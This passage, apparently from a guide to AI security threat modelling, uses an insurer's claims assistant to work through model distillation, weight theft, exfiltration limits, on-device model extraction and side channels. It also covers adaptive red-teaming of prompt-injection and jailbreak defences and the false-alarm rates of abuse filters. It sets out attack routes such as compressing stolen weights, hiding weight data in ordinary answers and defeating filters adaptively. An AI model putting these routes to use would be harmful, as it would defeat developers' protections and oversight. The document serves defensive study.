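It is also unclear how much the campaigns achieved. Techzine says the Alibaba campaign may have failed because Claude can recognise distillation and respond unhelpfully, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, says it is now clear that China's efficiency gains didn't rest on engineering alone.

Distilled answers can't have replaced V3's initial training, because there were too few of them. If an exchange contains 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens for the model's initial training, about 50,000 times as many. Even all 16 million exchanges would come to only about 0.2% of that amount.

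They could have mattered a great deal in fine-tuning, which needs far less data than pretraining. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into a series of smaller open models, with surprisingly good results. Distillation probably explains a fair amount of how these companies' models learned to reason and use tools, but very little of how they learned everything else.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does omit that cost if DeepSeek used such data, but DeepSeek had already said that it excluded earlier research and experiments, so nobody should have read it as the full cost of building the model.

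### The entry for the assistant's abilities

The insurer can estimate how many answers a rival would need by trying to copy its own assistant. Suppose the open model the assistant was built on settles 55% of a set of invented claims correctly, and the assistant settles 75%. The insurer trains copies of the open model on different numbers of the assistant's answers. A copy trained on 10,000 answers settles 58% of the claims correctly, compared with 64% for 50,000 answers and 72% for 200,000. A rival with 50,000 answers would therefore gain a little under half of the improvement that came from fine-tuning.

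At 2,000 requests a day, a partner could collect 60,000 answers in a month, which is too many. Large partners need that limit, so a better rule than lowering it for everyone is to require every request to refer to an open claim and to allow 30 requests per claim. Under this rule, a shell company with no customers can't make any requests, and a partner that opens 300 claims a month can make 9,000, so it needs more than five months to collect 50,000 answers.

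Even so, the insurer should protect the model file first, since bribing an administrator was the cheaper route in the earlier attack tree.

| Field | Entry for copying the assistant through its answers |
|---|---|
| Asset | The confidentiality of the assistant's skill at handling claims, as far as fine-tuning added it to the open model |
| Adversary and access | A rival insurer that knows the open model and can spend £200,000. It sets up false partner firms or works with a real one, and has only query access |
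| Route | It spreads questions over several firms, collects the answers, and trains its own copy of the open model on them |
| Guardrail and its place | Before access: checks of each firm's owners and customers. At the gateway: answers without probabilities or reasoning traces; 30 requests for each open claim; one limit for all firms with the same owner; an alarm for similar questions from different firms. In the contract: no training on answers, no sale of records, and deletion after 90 days |
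| Test | Every six months, testers run five invented partner firms that stay within their limits and ask coordinated questions. The test fails if nobody links the firms within a week. A second tester trains a copy on 50,000 answers, and that test fails if the copy gains more than half of what fine-tuning added |
| Residual risk | A real partner could collect 50,000 answers in less than six months, or several could pool their records, and the insurer might never find out. The head of partner services accepts this in writing |
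| Event that triggers review | A higher limit, a reseller, an interface that returns probabilities or reasoning, a new version of the assistant, or a rival product that makes the same unusual mistakes |

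## Theft of weights and reverse engineering

In the earlier attack tree, a rival would pay £200,000 to imitate the assistant from its answers but only £50,000 to bribe an administrator for the weights file. The file is also worth more, because it gives the rival the assistant itself.

An attacker with no accomplice at the insurer might still get a model out of a program on his own phone, or learn about a model's design from the hardware it runs on. These attackers start with different access, so stopping them requires different guardrails.

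| Threat | Who could do it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the weights file | A hacker who breaks into a server, or an employee or supplier with access | An exact working copy |
| Recovering a model from a device or program | Anyone who owns the device or downloads the program | A working copy of that model, and any access keys in the program |
| Inferring a model's design from physical or timing signals | Someone who shares the hardware, gets close to it or can time its responses | Mostly details of the model's structure, and occasionally some weights |

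### RAND's routes and levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, used interviews with 32 experts to list 38 routes to the weights of a leading model. It sorts them into nine classes:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw in software that nobody has updated
- using someone else's credentials, after guessing a password or tricking its owner
- undermining the access-control system, for example through a weakness in its encryption
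- going round the main defences, for example to a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacking the AI software, or copying the model through its answers
- reaching isolated networks, tapping cables or picking up signals from the hardware
- entering the building or tampering with devices
- attacking a supplier
- bribing, threatening or planting employees.

Strong protection against one class of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. The leaks it cites, from Meta and Mistral, didn't require a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

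RAND also defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; encryption keys in a key management system; outside security reviews |
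| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them; approval by two people for changes to sensitive code; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into the hardware; encryption of the weights during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

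SL2 doesn't cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks at that level. This matters to the insurer because its rival may lack hacking skill but can afford to bribe an insider. The insurer should therefore adopt SL3's insider measures, even if it doesn't need the rest of SL3.

The administrator may not know that he is helping a rival. RAND notes that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and might present the bribe as payment for trying out a product. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. The insurer could probably manage with two, neither of whom can make a copy alone.

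The levels summarise expert judgement, not measured success rates. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would stop everybody and others thinking nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in mid-2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

The levels may also be out of date. RAND associates a large supply of undiscovered software flaws with state hackers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model can find such flaws, and ways to exploit them, in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If criminals get hold of a model like that, the SL3 measures may no longer stop them.

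### Which levels developers meet

Lisa Thiergart, in her talk *Security*, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody states the levels publicly.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its own ASL-3 standard, which includes measures to protect weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic lists limits on outgoing traffic, controls on the software that staff devices can run, and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. The target is close to RAND's SL3, but this doesn't show that Anthropic has all of RAND's measures. Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect.

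OpenAI's post on Astra describes refusals, classifiers and monitoring, but not how the company protects the model's weights. The post is about misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, so the omission is not evidence of poor protection. But the safeguards depend on the weights staying secure. The classifiers and monitoring run on OpenAI's side, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without them. The refusals are trained into the weights, but the thief could try to remove them with further training.

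Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), signatories with the most capable models must specify which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, much like SL3. The insurer's assistant is very unlikely to fall under these rules, but naming the attackers is good practice for any company.

### How much time a traffic limit buys

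The weights of a leading model are so large that sending them out takes time. Anthropic takes advantage of this by limiting outgoing traffic and blocking suspicious transfers. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of the system would find it very hard to send out the weights before being detected.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit a second can send that in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days. If a thief can compress $S$ gigabytes by a factor of $k$ and use $n$ routes, each with a daily limit of $B$ gigabytes, the number of days he needs is

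$$T = \frac{S}{k \, n \, B}.$$

The extra time is useful only if the defender is monitoring for theft. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance of noticing it before it is complete is $1 - 0.95^T$, where $T$ is the number of days the theft takes.

| Situation | Data to send | Time | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second, no daily limit | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 0.5% |
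| 10 GB a day | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 99% |
| 10 GB a day, with compression | 144 GB | 14.4 days | 52% |
| Four routes of 10 GB a day each, with compression | 144 GB | 3.6 days | 17% |

The amount of compression in the table comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, in which Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and then repaired it with further training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training.

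Brown and colleagues claim that a thief could compress a model by up to 100 times with little loss. The evidence for the upper end of that range is weak, because for the largest model they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but not how well the compressed model worked. A defender should still assume that compression could make the theft several times faster.

The calculation also assumes that the weights must leave over a network with limited bandwidth. An administrator could carry a terabyte out on a disk, or find a backup on a network without a bandwidth limit. An attacker who controls the software that enforces the limit can switch the limit off, so at SL4 RAND recommends that hardware enforce it, for instance with low-bandwidth cables.

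A traffic limit does very little to protect the insurer. Its assistant consists of an open model and the changes made by fine-tuning, which companies often store in a small separate file called an adapter. A thief can download the open model from the internet, so he needs to steal only the adapter. He could send out a 200-megabyte adapter in less than five hours under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

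### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A popular service can't set a very low output limit, because its customers need answers. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests that a protected installation should send out no more than 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is about 137 megabytes a day. If an average user receives 30 kilobytes of text a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, each installation could serve only about 4,600 people. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to service.

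An attacker who controls the server could also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate trusted server. That server runs the same model on the same input with the same random numbers, and checks how likely the model was to produce each token. Even honest answers don't always match exactly, because of small differences between computers.

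In their test on a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the developer may have released a better model.

Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to whole answers and the insurer sends 80,000 a day, the first figure means up to 800 false alarms a day and the second means 8. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that can run after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The test failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 answers.

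At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. Checking answers can therefore make it impractical to steal a large model, but it doesn't protect a key or password on the same server. The key that protects the weights should stay in separate hardware that never releases it.

If prevention fails, a watermark in the weights may help trace the theft. Brown and colleagues embedded a code for the time and origin of a copy. The code survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The insurer would also need to examine the rival's weights to find the watermark, and the rival is unlikely to allow that without a court order.

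### Models and keys inside programs

Suppose the insurer puts a small model in its phone app to estimate repair costs from photographs. Anyone who downloads the app, customer or not, then has a copy of the weights and can study it for as long as they like on a phone they fully control.

Encrypting the model protects it during download and on a lost phone. But the app has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the phone may then be able to read them from memory. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) found that 41% of the Android machine-learning apps it studied didn't protect their models at all, and that fairly simple methods could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did.

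Secure hardware, which Moia and colleagues recommend alongside encryption, can keep the decrypted weights out of reach of other programs. OWASP considers it potentially very effective on a running system, but RAND warned in 2024 that the versions then available for graphics processors didn't protect against physical attacks. The insurer has to worry about attackers who have the device, so it should check what a particular phone's hardware protects against.

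Obfuscation means storing the model in a deliberately confusing form. It slows the attacker but doesn't deny him anything he needs, since the phone still has to run the model. This can be worthwhile if the insurer replaces the model every few months, but it won't protect a secret that has to last for years.

Access keys are a more serious problem than the model. If the app contains one key for the insurer's servers that all customers share, anyone who finds it can send requests as the app. RAND cites a 2023 scan of PyPI, a public library of software packages, that found 57 working keys for Amazon's cloud service. Encrypting the key doesn't solve this, for the same reason as before. The server should give each customer a short-lived key after login that works only for that customer's claims.

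### What the hardware gives away

A model's running time, power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on what it is computing. OWASP warns that an observer may be able to use these signals to infer the model's structure, the kind of data it processes or even particular weights. This differs from the eavesdropping on encrypted answers described earlier, which reveals what a customer asked about.

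Guardrails against side-channel attacks include random delays, shielding and keeping untrusted devices out of the room. At SL5, RAND recommends making every computation take the same time. This removes the timing signal but makes quick requests as slow as the slowest. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible these attacks are.

An attacker who wants a model's design may have easier options than stealing its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats design know-how as a separate asset and lists 44 ways to obtain it. Much of this know-how is short enough to pass on in a conversation, and the study's participants rated routes that rely on people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Stolen weights can also reveal some of it. Developers therefore need to protect their servers and limit how much any one employee knows.

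The insurer can skip most of this, because it uses an open model whose design is already public. An administrator can copy the adapter to his laptop, and the insurer should prevent that before it pays for electromagnetic shielding.

### What a thief can do in private

OWASP points out that an attacker with a copy of a model avoids rate limits, access controls and detection. Suppose a fraudster wants to try 60,000 versions of an invoice to find one that an insurer's AI assistant wrongly approves. At 2,000 requests a day, this would take a month and fill the insurer's logs with suspicious invoices. If he has a copy that handles ten requests a second, he can finish in 100 minutes, and the insurer sees only the invoice that works.

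The theft also weakens the protection of the claim letters, because the thief can bypass the filter and see the withheld probabilities. Only the placeholders and differential privacy still protect the letters.

After a theft, the insurer should assume that the thief is looking for weaknesses in the current version of the model. Releasing a new version may make some of his findings useless, but similar models often share weaknesses. Checks outside the model, such as a clerk's approval for every payment above £500, are more dependable because the thief can't practise against them on his copy.

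### Openly released weights

RAND excludes openly released models, because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The EU code makes a similar exception for models less capable than one whose weights are already public. But releasing a model's weights removes only some of the threats.

| Threat entry | What happens after release |
|---|---|
| Theft of the weights, recovery from a device, or copying through answers | It falls away for the released model |
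| Extraction of training data and membership inference | It becomes more serious, because anyone can attack without limits or logs |
| Leakage from context | It remains for every organisation that puts private data into the context |
| Reward hacking | It remains for the developer during training, and for anyone who trains the model further |
| Tampering with the weights | It remains, because a user may download an altered copy |

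The developer can't recall released weights if someone later finds private data in them. It should therefore run its extraction and membership tests with full access before release, and discount any protection from filters. Users can detect tampering by computing a download's checksum, a short number derived from the file, and comparing it with the one the developer published. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the number, but not that the original was safe.

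The insurer's adapter is still secret, so it needs an entry for theft. But a fraudster can practise on the open model without stealing anything, and some attacks that work there will probably work on the assistant. The insurer should test the assistant with attacks developed on the open model, and shouldn't rely on the adapter's secrecy to prevent prompt injection.

### The entries for the adapter and the phone model

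The insurer can try to keep the adapter secret, but it has to assume that someone will extract the phone model. The second test therefore checks what the attacker could do with the app's contents. The figures are invented.

| Field | An insider copies the assistant's adapter | An outsider takes the model from the phone app |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The confidentiality of the adapter, which holds the assistant's skill and possibly parts of claim letters | The confidentiality of the photo model, the app's keys and any personal data in either |
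| Adversary and access | An administrator with a valid login, whom a rival has offered £50,000 | Anyone who downloads the app, with full control of the phone and unlimited time |
| Route | He copies the 200-megabyte file from a server, a backup or an engineer's laptop and passes it on | He reads the weights or keys from the app's files or the phone's memory |
| Guardrail and its place | In storage: encryption, with the key in separate hardware; approval by two people for every copy; no copies on laptops. On the network: an alarm for transfers to new destinations | Before training: no claim letters or customers' photographs. In the app: encryption and obfuscation, to slow him down. On the server: short-lived keys for each customer, and a separate check of every estimate before payment |
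| Test | Every six months, a tester with an administrator's login tries to remove a harmless file of the same size by network, backup and disk. The test fails if he succeeds | Before each release, a tester has a week to take the app apart. The test fails if he finds personal data or a key that works for another customer, but not if he extracts the model |
| Residual risk | Two administrators could work together, and the file is small enough to leave before anyone reacts. The head of IT accepts this in writing | A rival can use the photo model, and fraudsters can practise on it. The head of claims accepts this in writing |
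| Event that triggers review | A new copy or backup, a change of administrator, a new hosting supplier, or signs that a rival has the adapter | A more valuable model in the app, a new function that uses a key, or payments based on the app's estimate alone |

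## Testing guardrails and handling conflicts between them

To test a guardrail, the tester should act as the adversary named in its threat entry. For the planted invoice, the tester has no login and can only submit documents. He succeeds if he accesses customers' data, even if a filter raises an alarm.

Security engineers normally assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, because designs leak and employees change jobs. The tester should therefore test adaptively, by reading the guardrail's documentation, watching how the system responds to each attempt and changing approach accordingly. A fixed test, by contrast, runs through a list of attacks prepared earlier, often against a different system.

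The tester can also have more access than the entry assumes. If he fails even with full access to the model, a partner who can only send queries would probably fail too. If he succeeds, the insurer still has to find out whether a partner could do the same.

Reward hacking has no adversary who could read the documentation, so the nearest equivalent test is to train a copy of the assistant against the new score for a while and have clerks read the claims it closes. Training may expose flaws in the score that a fixed set of test claims would miss.

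### What adaptive testing found

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Originally, reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence marks off parts of the prompt, much as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put markers around emails. Attacks on it succeeded as little as 1% of the time in a fixed test, but more than 95% of the time in an adaptive one. Of the four filters tested, the most resistant failed against 71% of attacks.

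On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

These results don't show how hard the attacks would be for a fraudster. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. When they attacked filters, their program could see the filter's confidence score, which somebody who submits an invoice normally can't. All 12 defences depend on how a model behaves and none is an access control, so the results give much more reason to distrust markers around an email than to distrust a permission check at retrieval.

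*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly found that, on a small open model, some defences that did very well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

Fixed tests are still worth running after every update, because they take few resources and catch old flaws that have returned. But Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that a measured success rate is an estimate only for the family of attacks tested. The insurer should record that family next to the rate, along with the tester's access and budget.

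### What a clean result allows

Suppose a tester makes 150 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^{150}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{150} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{150} = 2\%.$$

This is the **rule of three**, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials with no events. Medical researchers use it for side effects that a trial didn't observe, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. A 2% success rate would be a serious weakness, since an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 35 attempts.

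The limit is higher when the attempts resemble one another. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, for example, ran 50 prompts three times each and counted 150 interactions. If a prompt that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add almost nothing, and the limit is closer to 3/50, or 6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this. With groups of $m$ similar trials and a correlation $\rho$ within each group, $n$ trials are worth roughly

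$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the 150 trials were variations on five ideas, with 30 trials for each, even a correlation of 0.1 between trials of the same idea would make them equivalent to about 38 independent trials and raise the limit to about 8%. The formula is only an approximation. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found related prompts in widely used benchmarks, so treating every prompt as independent overstates the evidence these benchmarks provide.

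Repeating an attack is useful because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) observed this with unchanged requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Two testers could therefore correctly report 1% and 98% for the same weakness, if one measured success per attempt and the other measured success within 392 attempts. The tester should try each attack about as often as the adversary could, and report the number of attempts.

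Adaptive testing produces far fewer independent trials. Kaur explains that a tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. For a second, the insurer has to start again with a different tester who doesn't know the first one's results.

One such campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling weak systems from sound ones. The insurer can measure this by giving them a copy of the system with a hole in it, without telling them. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds of a weak system by

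$$\frac{1 - 0.1}{1 - 0.9} = 9.$$

If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of the sound systems, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. So a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative.

Kaur also works out how much evidence the insurer needs before release. If releasing a weak system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the system is weak should be no higher than 1 to 100. If the odds start even, two failed campaigns lower them to 1 to 81 and three lower them to 1 to 729, so the insurer needs three. This calculation is probably optimistic, because a hole that the insurer planted may be easier to find than one it doesn't know about.

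The result also depends on who scores the attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the success rate of repeated requests was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal review by people. Asking the same model to judge again doesn't help much, since *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were typically worth between one and two independent ratings. For customers' data, the insurer can avoid most of this scoring problem by planting invented account numbers and searching for them in whatever leaves the network.

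### When nearly every alarm is false

A guardrail can pass an adaptive test and still be unusable because it wrongly flags too many honest users' requests. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would catch 990 malicious requests a day and flag about 100,000 honest ones.

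| | Malicious requests | Honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 99,899,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are true. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is malicious, and the filter flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

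Catching every attack would add only 10 true alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 90,000 false alarms, though 91% of the remaining alarms would still be false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in content moderation. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violent crime, calculates that when 1% of cases are real, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a real case as any other for half its flags to be right. When 1 in 100,000 is real, the ratio must be about 100,000, and the provider's filter has a ratio of only 990.

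Detectors of hijacked agents have this problem too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUC of 0.879, set to catch about 80% of attacks. When 2% of the agents' runs contained an attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs contained an attack, 0.4% of its alerts would be true. Several detectors in the paper also flagged difficult but harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so a test that uses only ordinary harmless runs will understate the rate of false alerts.

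This should affect what happens after an alarm. Blocking a single answer may be acceptable, because an honest user can rephrase the question or ask a person. Closing accounts automatically is much worse. Someone who sends ten harmless requests a day for a year would trigger between three and four false alarms on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. Closing accounts after one alarm would therefore eventually remove nearly all regular customers.

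That calculation assumes false alarms are spread evenly, which makes the filter look better than it is. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's safety filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally did better, but people who do specialised work are still likely to get most of the false alarms. For the insurer, that might be a hospital that asks about unusual injuries every day.

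Human review of every alarm is also impractical at this size. At three minutes each, 101,000 alarms would take about 630 people working eight-hour days. A second automatic check could reduce the number. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 940 true and 1,000 false alarms would remain, which 12 people could review. The real figures would probably be worse, since an honest request that triggers one check may well trigger the next.

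OWASP recommends matching the response to how likely the alarm is to be correct and how much harm is possible, which sometimes means only logging the event. More than 99 in 100 blocked requests are legitimate, so whoever reviews an appeal shouldn't assume guilt. The reviewer should be able to see the request and restore access quickly, but shouldn't explain exactly what triggered the filter, because some appeals will come from attackers.

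The insurer is in an easier position. It gets about 80 false alarms a day, which one clerk could read in four hours. Its permission check doesn't have this problem, because it looks up who may open a file instead of inferring anyone's intentions.

### Hidden reasoning and outside scrutiny

A guardrail can also harm honest users when it works perfectly. If the insurer hides the assistant's reasoning traces, a rival has less to copy, but a customer who gets £1,400 for a ruined carpet can't see that the assistant deducted £300 for wear, so he may never find out that there was a deduction to dispute.

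The insurer loses nothing, since it can still read the traces. OWASP suggests logging agents' traces and comparing the stated plan with the actions that follow, but warns that a trace is output and may not describe the model's actual computation. Outside researchers need the developer's permission to read the traces. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in relied on transcripts that OpenAI let METR's investigators read, so someone with an ordinary user account couldn't have written it.

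The insurer can reduce the conflict by giving customers a short explanation with the relevant clause and each deduction, and by letting an outside auditor read full traces under contract. The explanations would somewhat help someone trying to copy the model, but the insurer should accept that because customers would otherwise lose money through mistakes they could not notice.

### Logs as a new asset

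Detecting abuse requires records. The alarm for similar questions from different firms, for instance, works only if the insurer keeps the questions. But at 80,000 requests a day, one day's log has four times as many entries as the fine-tuning set has claim letters, and many of those entries describe injuries or include bank details. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a report that 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok had become visible on Google. Those conversations may not have come from security logs, but a prompt log contains the same kind of text.

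Keeping less log data is the obvious solution, but it has drawbacks too. OWASP notes that companies are expected to keep records for several years under some regulations, and that investigators may need to stop the routine deletion of logs after an incident. It also says that logs can hold summaries or hashes (short codes computed from a text) in place of some details. Ordinary hashes can show that two firms sent exactly the same question, but not that one firm sent a reworded version. The insurer could keep times, accounts and permission decisions for years, delete the full text after 30 days, and keep flagged conversations until someone has reviewed them. It would then miss a copying campaign that only becomes visible over several months of text.

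Comparing requests across customers can leak information even if nobody steals the log. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied a defence that rejects a query if it resembles an earlier one from any user. An outsider can submit a guess and learn from the rejection that somebody else has already sent it. In a test with 2,000 images, half of them earlier queries, the researchers correctly determined whether each image had been queried before. Checking each account separately would avoid the leak but miss an attacker who spreads queries across many accounts. The insurer can do better by sending the alarm to its staff and answering the request as usual, so that a partner learns nothing about other firms' questions.

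### Identity checks

Checking who is behind an account is one of the better defences against fake customers copying the model. The checks are a modest burden for the insurer's 40 partner firms, but equally strict checks would be harder on claimants, since a person whose house has just burned down may have no passport to show. The checks also create another store of sensitive data, like the pictures of identity documents in Shostack's example.

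The insurer can ask for strong proof of identity only where a false identity would do serious damage, such as before it changes the bank account for a payment. It should offer another route for people without documents, then record the result of the check and delete the picture. It can estimate the burden on honest people by counting those who start a check, give up, and later prove their identity another way.

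### A filter that reveals what it protects

In the earlier entry for extraction, the insurer used a filter to block copies of claim letters. Such a filter has to compare the assistant's output with the letters, and Debenedetti and colleagues showed that outsiders can learn about the protected text from the filter's decisions. If the filter blocks every exact copy, any passage the assistant produces cannot be in the letters. An adversary can therefore rule out wrong guesses, and with more work can often tell that the filter blocked a correct one.

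Debenedetti and colleagues used this to work out that the training data of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ended in October 2021. They also simulated a filter with a list of 1,000 secret keys that the language model had never trained on, and recovered about 90% of the keys with around 340,000 queries on average. A partner of the insurer would need 170 days to send that many queries, but checking a single guess about a claimant takes far fewer.

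Differential privacy doesn't help, because its guarantee covers the model and not a filter that reads the letters directly. So the insurer's estimate that an ideal attack could identify about 110 of 15,000 customers no longer holds once the filter is running.

Removing duplicates can also weaken the guarantee, because one person's record may determine whether the program deletes another's. In an experiment with planted near-duplicates, training with a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 3 had an actual $\varepsilon$ of at least 22. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in is worse. The insurer can avoid this conflict by removing duplicates only within each customer's own letters.

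### Deciding, and accepting what remains

When two guardrails conflict, a team should first look for a design that avoids the conflict, as with the silent alarm. If it can't find one, it should compare the residual risks of each option across all the affected entries and name who would bear them. These risks don't have to be in the same unit. A manager who sees both can choose between some exposed claims and some blocked answers without assigning a monetary value to either.

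For the filter on claim letters, the insurer has three options:

| Option | Risk that a letter's contents leak | Risk that someone learns who made a claim | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter built from the letters | Exact and near copies rarely get out; paraphrases may | No useful limit for an adversary who can guess a letter well | Customers whose claims become known |
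| Use no filter | Depends on the placeholders and differential privacy | About 110 of 15,000 customers at most, with one outsider in a thousand wrongly named | Customers with a recognisable story or a detail that the placeholders missed |
| Block every account or policy number that isn't in a file the user may open | Known kinds of number rarely get out; stories may | The same as with no filter | Partners, when it blocks a harmless number |

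Next, the insurer runs its extraction test with the letter filter switched off. If the reviewer confirms no leaks in the 20,000 letters, the filter is preventing little that the test can detect. It also removes the limit on membership inference, so the insurer chooses the third option. If the reviewer does confirm a leak, the insurer has to repair the placeholders and fine-tune again before comparing the options.

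The new filter must never consult the letters or other people's files. The output scan in the entry for partners also has to change, because it looks for identifiers from files the user may not open, and a partner could use it to confirm that a particular policy number exists.

Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, and it should be a person with the authority to pay for a better guardrail, since anyone else can only point out the risk. Here, the head of claims would be accepting a risk to customers, who don't know about it and can't object. The insurer should therefore also require the agreement of its data protection officer, who doesn't report to her.

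The record should include the two rejected options, the test results with their upper limits, and the names of both people. "No leaks found" would be a poor entry, because the next manager might read it as a leak rate of zero. The acceptance should expire after a year, or sooner if the insurer adds letters, changes the base model or finds a leak.

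## How threat lists are kept current

ATLAS listed 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 101 by the end of May 2026 (MITRE, 2026). If a team compared its attack trees with ATLAS in September, its threat model would have been out of date eight months later, even if its own system hadn't changed. How often a team needs to repeat the comparison depends on how each list adds new threats and what evidence its maintainers accept.

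### Who decides, and on what evidence

| List | Who decides | What a new entry needs | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, with proposals from companies and the public | Research, a demonstration or a real incident | Monthly since spring 2026 |
| OWASP AI Exchange | A group of over 170 selected authors | Acceptance by those authors | Continuously |
| OWASP Top 10 for language models | A project team, with a community vote | Enough importance to rank among ten | Editions for 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
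| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Its authors, after public comment | Support from research or experts | A new edition every year or two |
| ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 | National standards bodies, by vote | Agreement among those bodies | Rarely, once final |

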